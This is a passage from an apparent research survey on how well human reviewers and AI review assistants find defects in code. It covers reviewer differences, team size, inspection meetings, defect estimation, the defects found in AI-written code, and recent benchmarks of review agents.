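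Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have paid less attention by the end. Most said afterwards that position hadn't affected whether they found the defects, but they may be poor judges of this, since each saw only one order.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source Java projects. Files that came later in a change received fewer comments, even after allowing for lines changed and whether the file contained tests. Comment counts are a poor measure of defects found, but the pattern makes it less likely that the experiment's result was specific to its five files.

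#### How large is this beside the differences between people?

In the memory experiment, reviewers found about 35 percent of the defects in each large change, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for one change and 22 for the other. The formula from the previous section suggests that luck alone would give equally able reviewers standard deviations of roughly 16 and 15 points. Removing the effect of luck leaves a standard deviation of about 18 and 17 points in the reviewers' true rates. Allowing for some defects being easier to find than others would raise these figures, and allowing for the reduced effort on the second large review would lower them.

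The file-position experiment gives a lower and much less certain estimate of how much reviewers differ. In that experiment, 26 people found both defects, compared with the roughly 24 expected if finding one were unrelated to finding the other. This implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between reviewers, with a confidence interval from zero to about 26. The estimate from the 2022 security experiment was higher, at 28 points, perhaps because its two flaws were more alike than the file-position experiment's discount-boundary defect and missing "break".

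Moving a faulty file from first to last reduced detection by 25 points for one defect and 9 for the other. The average, 17 points, is about the effect of replacing an average reviewer with one a standard deviation worse. Going from a 31-line change to a 490-line one seems to have reduced detection of swapped values by more than twice as much. A company that compared its reviewers without allowing for file order and change size could easily mistake someone who receives large changes for a bad reviewer.

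These conditions are also easy to change. A team can ask for smaller changes, and a tool can put the riskiest files first, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest. But putting one file first moves another to the end, so reordering helps only if someone can guess where the defects are. An author who doesn't know that a file is faulty may well leave it last.

### Teaching people how to read code

If good reviewers follow a better procedure, others might learn it. Researchers have tested many reading techniques, which are instructions for how to go through the code, with conflicting results. Uwano and colleagues list experiments in which another technique did slightly better than a checklist, one in which the checklist did better, and several with no significant difference.

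In an experiment by Thelin and colleagues, inspectors who followed "usage-based reading" found, on average, 1.2 to 1.5 times as many defects as those who used a checklist, but the differences between inspectors using the same technique were much larger.

In usage-based reading, inspectors start from a list of tasks users will do with the program, ranked by importance, and trace each one through the design or code. McMeekin and colleagues tested it on code, along with an ordinary checklist and use-case reading, which is similar but doesn't rank the tasks.

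| Technique | Professionals, defects found of 14 | Students, defects found of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-based reading | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Checklist | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Use-case reading | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The differences between techniques were not statistically significant in either group. Only 8 to 14 people used each technique, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. It was also a weak test of training, because the participants received an instruction sheet and started work without practising the technique first.

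The professionals complained that the checklist was restrictive and drew their attention to the program's structure rather than its purpose. But on average they found slightly more defects with it than with either alternative, so reviewers' opinions of a technique may be a poor guide to how well it works for them.

Dunsmore and colleagues designed a reading technique for delocalised defects. Baum and colleagues report that it had no significant effect on the share of defects people found, although a later experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues found that it helped people work faster. Porter and Votta's scenarios had the clearest success among professionals in the experiments described so far, but they were for requirements documents, and the benefit may not carry over to code. A Japanese eye-tracking project, summarised in KAKEN's *An analysis of implicit knowledge in software review*, concluded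 that design documents and code require different reading procedures.

#### Do weaker reviewers gain more?

Training would narrow the spread between reviewers only if it helped the weaker ones more. Carver describes signs of this in data from earlier inspection studies, many of them on requirements documents. Inexperienced inspectors needed detailed instructions to make up for what they didn't know, while too much detail seemed to make experienced inspectors find fewer defects. Giving everyone a detailed procedure might then make a team more uniform partly because its best reviewers would find less.

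In *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, Cooper (2010) makes the related criticism that designers of inspection techniques generally ignore differences between inspectors. He recommends using strong guidance selectively.

The experiments with code don't settle the question. In McMeekin and colleagues' experiment, professionals found an average of 1.2 fewer defects with use-case reading than with the checklist, and students found 1.5 fewer. With groups of this size, the gap between those two figures is too small to be evidence that the technique suited one group better. In Porter and Votta's experiment, results varied more among the professional teams that used scenarios than among those that didn't, but there were only four results with scenarios, and each combined the work of three people.

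Baum and colleagues tried to help reviewers with weaker memories by changing how the code was presented rather than how the reviewers worked. They put related parts of a change next to each other so that reviewers had less to remember. In one comparison that kept each file together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with a bad one. Among the eleven reviewers with below-median memory scores, the medians were 10.1 and 5.3. Both differences were in the hoped-for direction, but neither was statistically significant, and the advantage was less clear when the researchers ignored file boundaries.

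Reminding reviewers what to look for has had larger effects than teaching them how to read code, most clearly in the 2022 security experiment. Fregnan and colleagues describe a similar finding by Spadini and colleagues, who showed some reviewers an existing comment about a bug. The comment reminded reviewers of bugs they didn't usually look for and didn't make them overlook other kinds.

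## What several reviewers find together

Several people reviewing the same code find more defects than one person does, because one can catch what another misses. Differences between reviewers might therefore matter little in a group, but how many more defects the group finds depends mainly on whether its members tend to miss the same ones.

### The pooling formula

A team misses a defect only if every member misses it. If reviewer $i$ finds a defect with probability $p_i$, and the reviewers' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the $t$ reviewers finds it is

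$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_t)$$

*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) multiplies this probability by the number of defects in a document to get the number a team is expected to find.

Three reviewers with detection rates of 60, 40 and 20 percent miss 40, 60 and 80 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 19 percent, and find 81 percent. Three reviewers who each find 40 percent would together find 78 percent. The unequal team does slightly better because, for a given average, the product of the miss rates is largest when the rates are equal.

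Individual differences still matter, because the example only compares teams with the same average. Suppose reviewers' true detection rates average 40 percent with a standard deviation of 17 points, roughly the spread in the memory experiment. If a manager picks teams at random, the share of defects a team finds still has a standard deviation of about 15 points for pairs and 11 points for groups of three.

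Pooling reviewers can widen the relative gap in the share of defects they miss. A reviewer who finds 23 percent of defects misses 77 percent, less than twice the 43 percent missed by one who finds 57 percent. But three reviewers like the first together miss 46 percent, nearly six times the 8 percent missed by three like the second.

### Defects that everyone tends to miss

The independence assumption often fails because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose that half the defects are easy, with each reviewer finding 70 percent of them, and half are hard, with each finding 10 percent. Each reviewer's average is still 40 percent, but three of them together find much less than 78 percent:

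| | Easy half | Hard half | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Three reviewers | 97% | 27% | 62% |
| Five reviewers | 99.8% | 41% | 70% |

The second and third reviewers mostly find easy defects that the first has already reported. Having reviewers of unequal ability changed a team's result by less than three points, while shared blind spots lowered it by 16.

An experiment by Schneider and colleagues (1992), which Boodoo and colleagues summarise, suggests that different teams tend to miss the same defects. Nine teams of three graduate students inspected separately, and a moderator merged their reports. A single team found 35 percent of the defects on average, and all nine together found 78 percent. If the teams' results had been independent, they would have found about 98 percent together. The moderator may have lost a few defects while merging the reports,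 but nearly every team probably missed most of the rest.

For a single flaw, the formula works well if a manager picks reviewers at random from a large group and they work separately. In the 2021 security experiment, 65 percent of reviewers found the SQL injection at first and 21 percent found the unchecked quantity. At those rates, a team needs three reviewers for a 90 percent chance of finding the SQL injection and ten for the same chance of finding the unchecked quantity.

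Telling reviewers to look for defects they tend to miss can take much less effort than adding reviewers. In the 2022 experiment, 21 percent of reviewers without security instructions found the use of MD5, compared with 61 percent of those simply told to look for security problems. It would take about four reviewers without the instructions to have the same chance of finding it as one reviewer with them.

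### How many reviewers are worth paying for

Boodoo and colleagues list recommended inspection team sizes from 2 to 12 people. The recommendations differ partly because they use different definitions of the best size. If the aim is only to find as many defects as possible, there is no best size, since another reviewer always has some chance of finding something new.

Adding a reviewer makes sense if the new defects he finds justify the cost. If reviewers are equally able and independent, each finds the same number of defects on average, but only those the others missed are new. Three reviewers who each find 40 percent of defects leave 21.6 percent unfound, so each new defect a fourth finds costs 1/0.216, or about 4.6, times as much as one found by a lone reviewer. If finding a defect later, for example in testing, costs five times as much as finding it with a lone reviewer, the fourth is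 worth hiring but a fifth is not, because each new defect the fifth finds would cost 7.7 times as much.

Boodoo and colleagues made a similar calculation from real inspections. Sixteen professionals, most of whom had worked as programmers, each worked alone with a checklist to inspect an 18-page design for a shop's sales system. The design used UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing software, and had 19 known defects. The researchers then pooled the results for every possible nominal team (a group whose members never met), from the 120 pairs up to teams of 15. For each team size, they calculated how much of the later cost of finding defects the inspection would save.

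| Cost of finding and fixing a defect later, relative to one inspector's cost of finding it | Best team size, no meeting | Best team size, two-hour meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 2 |
| 5 times | 8 | 5 |
| 10 times | 15 | 9 |

These figures leave out the cost of fixing the defects found in the inspection. Including that cost generally makes the best team size somewhat smaller. Holding a meeting also makes it smaller, because everyone who attends has to be paid.

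The table shows that two reviewers can be too few when late defects take a lot of time to deal with, but the best team sizes may be different elsewhere. None of the sixteen inspectors had taken part in an inspection before, and less able inspectors leave more for others to find. The method may also overstate the best size. Boodoo and colleagues set the time for a late defect as a multiple of the individuals' average time per defect, so one person who found almost nothing would raise that assumed time and make large teams look more worthwhile. The best size may also differ between design documents and code, because running the program may be a quicker way to find defects that a code review missed.

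At Lucent, four reviewers did not find significantly more defects than two, but Boodoo and colleagues used a simulation to show how easily an experiment can miss such a difference. Simulated experiments comparing five teams of two with five teams of four, all inspecting the same document, detected the larger teams' advantage only 58 percent of the time. With ten teams of each size, this rose to 96 percent. The Lucent study had more inspections than that, but each covered different code, which made any difference harder to detect.

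The meetings may also have reduced the benefit of larger teams. Porter and colleagues found that individuals prepared about equally well in teams of two and four, and that teammates' findings seldom overlapped in either. The larger teams should therefore have arrived with more defects. But at the meetings they rejected a larger share of their members' findings, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the rejected items were real defects.

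### Whether meetings find more defects

Fagan expected the team to find most errors in the meeting, through discussion. Researchers have tested this by measuring the "meeting gain", the share of an inspection's defects first reported in the meeting. Votta found an average gain of about 5 percent in 20 design inspections at AT&T, while the typical gain in the Lucent code inspections was 30 percent.

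McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, used field notes from the code inspections to look for the reason. They could trace the gains in 40 percent of the inspections, and only 30 percent of those gains came during or just after a visible group discussion. Many of the others may have come from reading the code a second time.

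High gains were also associated with particular developers. Some developers used preparation to search for defects, while others used it to learn the code and searched in the meeting. This is another reason to be careful with rankings based on preparation reports, since a reviewer who seemed weak in preparation may have left the search for the meeting.

If the gains come from the second reading, reviewers could do that reading alone. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students in teams of three, using the same two requirements documents as Porter and Votta. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. In some teams, members searched alone in both sessions, and the researchers pooled their findings. In others, members searched alone and then met. In the rest, members first read the document without taking notes and did all their searching in the meeting.

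| | Water level | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Searched alone twice | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |
| Searched alone, then met | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Read, then searched in the meeting | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |

Searching alone twice gave the best average for each document. McCarthy and colleagues report an overall average of 46 percent for this method and 23 and 19 percent for the other two. These averages exaggerate this method's lead because four of its five results came from the water level document, in which teams generally found more defects. Giving the two documents equal weight reduces the lead to about 18 points, and even that figure is very uncertain because there were only 13 results in all.

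Other experiments also found little or no benefit from meetings in the number of defects found:

- In an experiment with 24 groups of three, Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, found that reviews with meetings cost significantly more and didn't find significantly more defects.
- *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles* reports experiments with code in COBOL, a business programming language. Groups that met did better than the average individual but no better than nominal groups.
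- *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the lists of 31 teams before and after they met to discuss a requirements document. The pooled lists from before the meeting contained significantly more defects, so the meetings lost more than they added.

In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, Porter and Johnson reanalysed their separate experiments on meetings and found very similar results. The evidence against meetings as a way to find defects is therefore fairly consistent, although much of it comes from students or from documents other than code.

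Meetings are more useful for removing false alarms, which accumulate when reviewers pool their findings. In both Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment and the COBOL experiments, groups that met filtered out some of them. At Lucent, only 13 percent of the issues that reviewers raised in preparation were true defects. Many of the others concerned maintenance, but an author with four such lists would still have a lot to sort through. Not everyone needs to attend the meeting, and Boodoo and colleagues suggest that a large team could prepare while only some of its members meet.

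### Estimating what the team missed

Even a large team can't tell from its list of findings how many defects are left. Capture-recapture, the method introduced at the start of this report, estimates the total from the overlap between reviewers. If two reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ defects, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

To estimate how many defects are left, subtract the number the two found between them, $n_1+n_2-m$.

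Unequal ability does not bias this formula. If the code has 100 defects and two independent reviewers find 60 and 20 percent of them, they should have about 12 in common, and 60 × 20 / 12 is 100. Methods that assume equally able reviewers, including the simplest ones for larger teams, are biased when abilities differ. For two reviewers, that assumption changes the formula to $(n_1+n_2)^2/4m$, which gives 133 in this example. Under that assumption, the small overlap implies many undiscovered defects, but it is partly due to one reviewer having found so few.

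Differences in how easily reviewers find each defect are a bigger problem, because they can increase or decrease the overlap between reviewers' findings. The table below shows three pairs of reviewers examining code with 100 defects. Each reviewer finds 40 on average, but the pairs differ in which defects they find. In the first pair, both reviewers find 70 percent of one half of the defects and 10 percent of the other half. In the last pair, each reviewer is good at finding the half that the other tends to miss.

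| Pair | In common | Found together | Estimated total | Estimated left | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 25 | 55 | 64 | 9 | 45 |
| No particular strengths | 16 | 64 | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| Opposite strengths | 7 | 73 | 229 | 156 | 27 |

The pair that misses the most defects gets the most reassuring estimate. The pair with opposite strengths gets the most alarming one, even though it finds the most defects. A team can't tell which kind of pair it has from the numbers of findings and matches alone. Recording which defects each of several reviewers found would help, because statisticians could then allow for some defects being harder to find than others.

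The estimate is also unreliable when reviewers find few defects. In the earlier example, three matches gave an estimate of 9.3 defects, but two would have given 14, and four would have given 7. A typical Lucent inspection covered about 300 lines and found only three or four true defects. With so few, two reviewers will often have none in common by chance. The method is therefore better suited to a large document with many defects than to a code change of a few dozen lines.

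### Choosing the second reviewer

The same table can help a team choose a second reviewer. The best choice is the reviewer who will find the most defects that the first one misses, who isn't always the one with the highest detection rate. Suppose the first reviewer finds 70 percent of the easy half of the defects and 10 percent of the hard half. A second reviewer with the same strengths, and so the same 40 percent average, would raise the team's total from 40 to 55 percent. A specialist who finds 10 percent of the easy half and 50 percent of the hard half averages only 30 percent but would raise the total to 64 percent. A team can judge a review assistant, an AI system that comments on code changes, in the same way.

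Few companies know their reviewers' strengths this precisely. In the 2022 security experiment, people who found one flaw were also more likely to find the other. Some reviewers may just be better at most things, which would make it hard to find a specialist who complements them. A manager can still avoid choosing two people with the same background, for instance by pairing someone who knows the program with someone who knows how attackers exploit its programming language.

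Another option is to give similar reviewers different things to look for. In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads a document from a particular point of view, such as a tester's or a designer's. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, tested the technique on UML design documents with 18 practitioners. Teams using it found 58 percent of the defects on average, 41 percent more than teams using a checklist. Laitenberger and colleagues also report that it did better than a checklist in the Bosch experiment, where 60 professional developers inspected code. Less overlap between reviewers' findings probably accounts for some of the benefit, but the instructions may also have helped each reviewer find more defects.

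Modern code review often involves only one or two reviewers, which saves time and effort but loses much of the benefit of pooling. If each reviewer finds 40 percent of defects, adding a second would raise the share found to 64 percent if the two were independent, or to 55 percent if they shared blind spots to the same degree as the first pair in the table. A third reviewer would add 14 points in the first case and 7 in the second.

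A second reviewer who can see the first one's comments isn't fully independent either. Spadini and colleagues found that an existing comment about a bug can remind reviewers to look for similar bugs, which suggests that seeing earlier comments sometimes helps. But Boodoo and colleagues cite research in which people in groups made less effort when they thought others would do the job. A reviewer who sees that a trusted colleague has already approved a change may well read it less carefully.

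When reviewers can see each other's comments, it is also harder to know how many defects a team misses. A reviewer has no reason to report a defect that someone else has already pointed out, so the records don't show who would have found it alone. A team could find out by occasionally having two people review the same large change without seeing each other's comments. Over enough changes, this would show which pairs tend to find different defects.

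## Reviewing AI-written code, with and without AI help

Most of the experiments described so far used human-written code. Reviewers now also have to check code from language models and coding agents, which are programs built on language models that plan a task, write the files and run them. Detection rates on this code could differ because it contains different defects, or because people read it differently when they know where it came from. Some reviewers also use an AI assistant, so the defects they report depend partly on what the assistant finds and how they respond to its comments.

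### The defects in AI-written code

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects with versions that three language models wrote from the same short descriptions. They checked all the code with one automatic tool for vulnerabilities and others for other faults. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

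| Author | Security warning, Python | Security warning, Java | Other warning, Python | Other warning, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 55% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 8.0% | 8.2% | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 62% | 27% |

Code from all three models drew more security warnings than human-written code, though Qwen's Python drew only slightly more. The other warnings show no such pattern and are a poor guide to defects. Nearly half of those about human-written Python came from a single rule against using parts of a program marked as internal, and programmers often break that rule on purpose.

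Human and AI code differed more consistently in the kinds of fault than in the totals. Human code had more tangled logic and careless error handling. The models' code was shorter and simpler, but it often accepted inputs it never used or contained leftover debugging messages. ChatGPT's Python drew six times as many warnings about command injection as human Python did. In command injection, an attacker gets the program to pass his own commands to the operating system. All three models' Java drew more warnings about writing sensitive information to a log. In the 2022 security experiment, only one of 33 reviewers noticed a flaw of that kind without being told to look for security problems.

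These results probably make current AI-written code look worse than it is. The ChatGPT model dates from April 2023, and the other two are also old. The comparison also somewhat favored the human functions, because they came from popular projects where other programmers had probably reviewed many of them, while the models' versions were first drafts.

*Secure Coding with AI* (2025) examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that ChatGPT had written for developers in real conversations, and concluded that this code was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by developers. The researchers ran automatic scanners and checked the warnings by hand, confirming 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, or 2 percent of the total. This figure isn't comparable with the percentages in the table, because the warnings behind those percentages were not checked by hand. It may also be too low,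 because many of the pieces were incomplete and the researchers could confirm only what a scanner had flagged.

CodeRabbit reported in December 2025 that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners say about review, lists the announcement among its web pages. CodeRabbit sells an AI review tool meant to catch such issues, so its result deserves less weight than the academic comparisons. Its count of "issues" may also include many that aren't defects.

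The best-known early studies had more alarming results. Pearce and colleagues (2022) found that about 40 percent of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people five short security tasks, and those with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code than those without. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, by the same researchers as *Secure Coding with AI*, points out that such studies used small artificial tasks and that some prompts already contained vulnerable code. Both studies also tested models that developers have long since replaced.

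#### What current coding agents produce

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested two much newer systems, the coding agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Scanners reported 6,721 problems in the 400 applications, about 17 each. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them, and the experiment had no human-written applications for comparison.

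The added paragraph reduced the number of reported problems per application by about a third. Coding agents, like the human reviewers in the 2022 experiment, evidently do better on security when asked to. But the paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages (ready-made components by other programmers) that the applications relied on. Of the 699 problems that the scanners rated as high severity, 542 were packages with known vulnerabilities. Even an excellent reviewer won't find these by reading the application's own code, but a tool that compares the list of packages with a public database can easily.

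Andročec also describes BaxBench, a test in which language models write server-side code for web applications. Roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack. A reviewer who only checks whether such programs work would approve a lot of vulnerable code.

#### Which of these defects are hard to notice

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies. The most commonly reported bugs made programs do the wrong thing or made them unreliable or slow. The counts don't show how common each kind is in practice, because they depend on what researchers chose to study, which was often short Python exercises.

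One of their examples is a function written by GPT-3.5 that checks whether the labels in a table are all lower-case or all upper-case. It works for ordinary labels but crashes if the first one is a number. The code looks sensible, so a reviewer has to think of this unusual input to see the problem.

Gao and colleagues also describe a survey by Tambon and colleagues of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models for coding. The respondents considered most bugs in the models' code easy to diagnose. The difficult ones were misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, mistakes that people also make. The holiday program that accepted a negative number of days had such a flaw, and only 21 percent of reviewers found it at first. Reviewers who struggle with these flaws in human-written code will probably struggle with them in AI-written code too.

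### How people read code labelled as AI-written

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Participants had up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, the researchers labelled certain passages as written by an AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had actually written all the code before AI coding tools became common. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one, which meant that any difference came from the label and not the code.

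Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, though the effect was negligible for very short passages and larger for complicated ones. For one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. For a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since people who read closely make shorter jumps. The label made no measurable difference to this distance, even though many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But jump length is a rough measure, because someone who spends ten seconds working out what one line does is reviewing it more carefully but may not make shorter jumps. Some of the extra time may also have gone on comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants said they had used.

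The interviews suggest one way AI-written code could increase the differences between reviewers. Twelve participants said they had judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI tended to expect correct logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. The second group should therefore be more likely to notice logic errors, even if both groups are equally skilled. However, the other 20 participants reported no change, and the eye movements didn't clearly distinguish the two groups.

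#### Few experiments have measured detection

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't score whether participants found them, so their experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. They cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. This is weak evidence that the label would help, because people also look longer at a bug after finding it.

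They also describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which labelling changes as machine-generated made reviewers look less at the code and more at the tests. Reviewers could then miss more defects, particularly if the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests and made the same wrong assumption in each.

A search found very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measured how many defects people find when reviewing AI-written code. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) includes a study of how many vulnerabilities people notice in a model's output, but its participants were using the model to complete coding tasks, not reviewing a colleague's change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' tiredness, judgement and tendency to trust automated work.

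There is more evidence about what reviewers say. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that AI has made reviewing more burdensome, partly because there is more code to review and partly because some authors take too little responsibility for what they submit. An author who hasn't read the code can't explain why it does something odd, so reviewers lose a useful source of information. However, these reports don't measure how many more defects reviewers miss.

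To measure the effect on detection, researchers could give the same tasks to programmers and coding agents, collect the defects that each naturally produced, and have professionals review both sets of code. Showing only half of the reviewers accurate labels of who wrote the code would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code. Each reviewer would need to face at least twenty defects of each origin to show how much individuals differ. None of the studies described here reports how much reviewers differ on AI-written code.

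### What reviewers do with an assistant's comments

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI review affects the person who reads it. Their 29 participants, all but one working as professional developers, wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues.

Participants did a third of the reviews without help. For another third, they started with a review by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid version at the time. For the rest, they started with a review that named every planted issue. Participants believed an AI had produced this review, but the researchers had written it and used ChatGPT to rephrase it.

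| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Planted issues reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

When participants had GPT-4's review, they reported more issues, but most of the extra ones were minor, and they did not report a larger share of the planted issues. The review included 42 percent of the planted issues on average. If participants had kept all of these and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reported about 71 percent.

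One explanation is that GPT-4 found only what people would have found anyway. But participants also seem to have searched less. They added an average of 4.7 issues to GPT-4's list, compared with the 7.7 they reported when working alone, and they concentrated their comments on the lines it had mentioned. Reviewers who all start from the same AI review may therefore miss more of the same defects, which would make a second reviewer less useful.

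The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the AI review. The statistical model estimated that the AI review multiplied the odds of reporting a planted issue by 1.0, meaning no change, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2. For a reviewer who would find half of the issues without the AI review, that interval corresponds to finding between 33 and 66 percent with it.

Tufano and colleagues describe the planted issues as high-severity, and two outside developers rated them as more severe on average than the other issues. However, only about 14 of the 48 planted issues were defects in this report's sense. The rest were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code. An assistant may affect the detection of defects and maintainability problems differently.

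This doesn't necessarily conflict with Spadini and colleagues' more favourable result for existing comments. A single comment may work as a reminder, while GPT-4's reviews contained about nine issues on average, enough to look complete.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people do their own review first and then read the AI review. This seems sensible because it keeps the reviewer's search independent and takes little extra effort. However, the experiment didn't test this order, and some people might search less carefully if they knew an AI review was coming.

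#### The cost in time

An AI review did not appear to save reviewers time, even when it was complete and correct, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. Reviewers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

Larger studies in companies had similar results. In a randomised trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when a tool displayed AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the fixes before approving a change. The delay disappeared when the researchers showed the fixes to the code's author but collapsed them for the reviewer. Cihan and colleagues (2025) studied 4,335 changes at companies using an AI reviewer. Developers acted on many of its comments, but changes took longer on average to close.

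### How many bugs current assistants find by themselves

Review assistants have improved a lot since the experiment with GPT-4. In October 2024, GPT-4o detected about 56 percent of the vulnerabilities in the ChatGPT-written code examined in *Secure Coding with AI*. Eleven months later, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each detected about 80 percent (46, 44 and 45 of the 56 vulnerabilities, respectively).

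These percentages are of little use for estimating false alarms, because the researchers knew that the files they gave the models were vulnerable. In one case, models reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file containing only one harmless line. The percentages may also be higher than they would be for vulnerabilities in general, because an automatic scanner had already flagged all 56.

The most detailed recent test, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, covers ordinary bugs. They collected 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught the bug in half of the changes before the project accepted the code, and had missed it in the other half, where someone found it later. Review agents, which can search the whole project before commenting, then examined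 each change without being told that it contained a bug.

The table shows how often an agent named the known bug among the five comments it ranked as most important.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that reviewers had missed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 2.2 |

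(The odds ratios are calculated from the percentages and don't appear in the paper.)

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the bugs overall, taking about ten minutes and costing about three dollars per change. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7 percent, and Yang and colleagues date the improvement to between February and July 2026. At that rate, even the latest figures may soon be out of date.

Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so has a commercial interest in Copilot, the tool they used to run the models. This matters little for the comparison between models, since all of them ran in Copilot. It is more of a reason for caution about the finding that Copilot did better than Claude Code.

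Several features of the test make it hard to say how well an agent would do in a particular team:

- It counts only known bugs, so it leaves out those that nobody has ever noticed, which may be harder to find.
- It doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, or roughly eight for every known bug it named. Some of the others may have identified real problems, but the author still has to read them all.
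- The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them without AI. The agents might do better or worse on AI-written code.

Agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5 percent on two large private codebases at a company, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. The need for such knowledge also explains an extreme result in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a very small test with planted bugs. AI reviewers caught some kinds of bug every time and others never. One function used the wrong formula for its field to estimate interest rates between two known points. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged a concern about whether the data was in order but judged the formula correct.

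### Whether people and assistants miss the same bugs

Yang and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how often an AI assistant finds bugs that human reviewers miss, but not of how often reviewers catch bugs. Reviewers caught exactly 50 percent of the bugs in the test because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The case-control studies of security flaws have the same limitation.

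The agent's two percentages don't depend on this choice. All four models in the table did better on the bugs that reviewers had caught than on the bugs they had missed, with odds of finding them between two and nearly three times as high. If people and agents missed bugs independently, an agent would find the same share of both. The models therefore share some of the human reviewers' blind spots, but not all of them. Claude Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed.

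The true overlap may be smaller. Yang and colleagues traced each missed bug back to the change that seemed to have introduced it, and this tracing sometimes picks the wrong change. An agent can't find a bug in a change that doesn't contain it, so such errors would make agents look worse on the missed bugs. The researchers used several filters to remove errors and judged 37 of 40 sampled tasks valid.

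If a team's reviewers catch a share $h$ of the bugs and an agent finds 64.2 percent of the rest, together they find

$$h + (1-h)\times 0.642$$

With $h$ at 50 percent, this gives the 82.1 percent that Yang and colleagues report for people and the agent combined, and with $h$ at 30 percent it gives 75 percent. Both figures assume that reviewers accept every correct comment and keep searching as hard as before. The experiment with GPT-4 suggests that the second assumption is too optimistic.

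#### What both find difficult

Agents and people have trouble with some of the same things. Agents found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds that an agent found a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files or running the program. People in the memory experiment also did worse on large changes, and Chromium OS's reviewers missed flaws more often when finding them required understanding more of the program.

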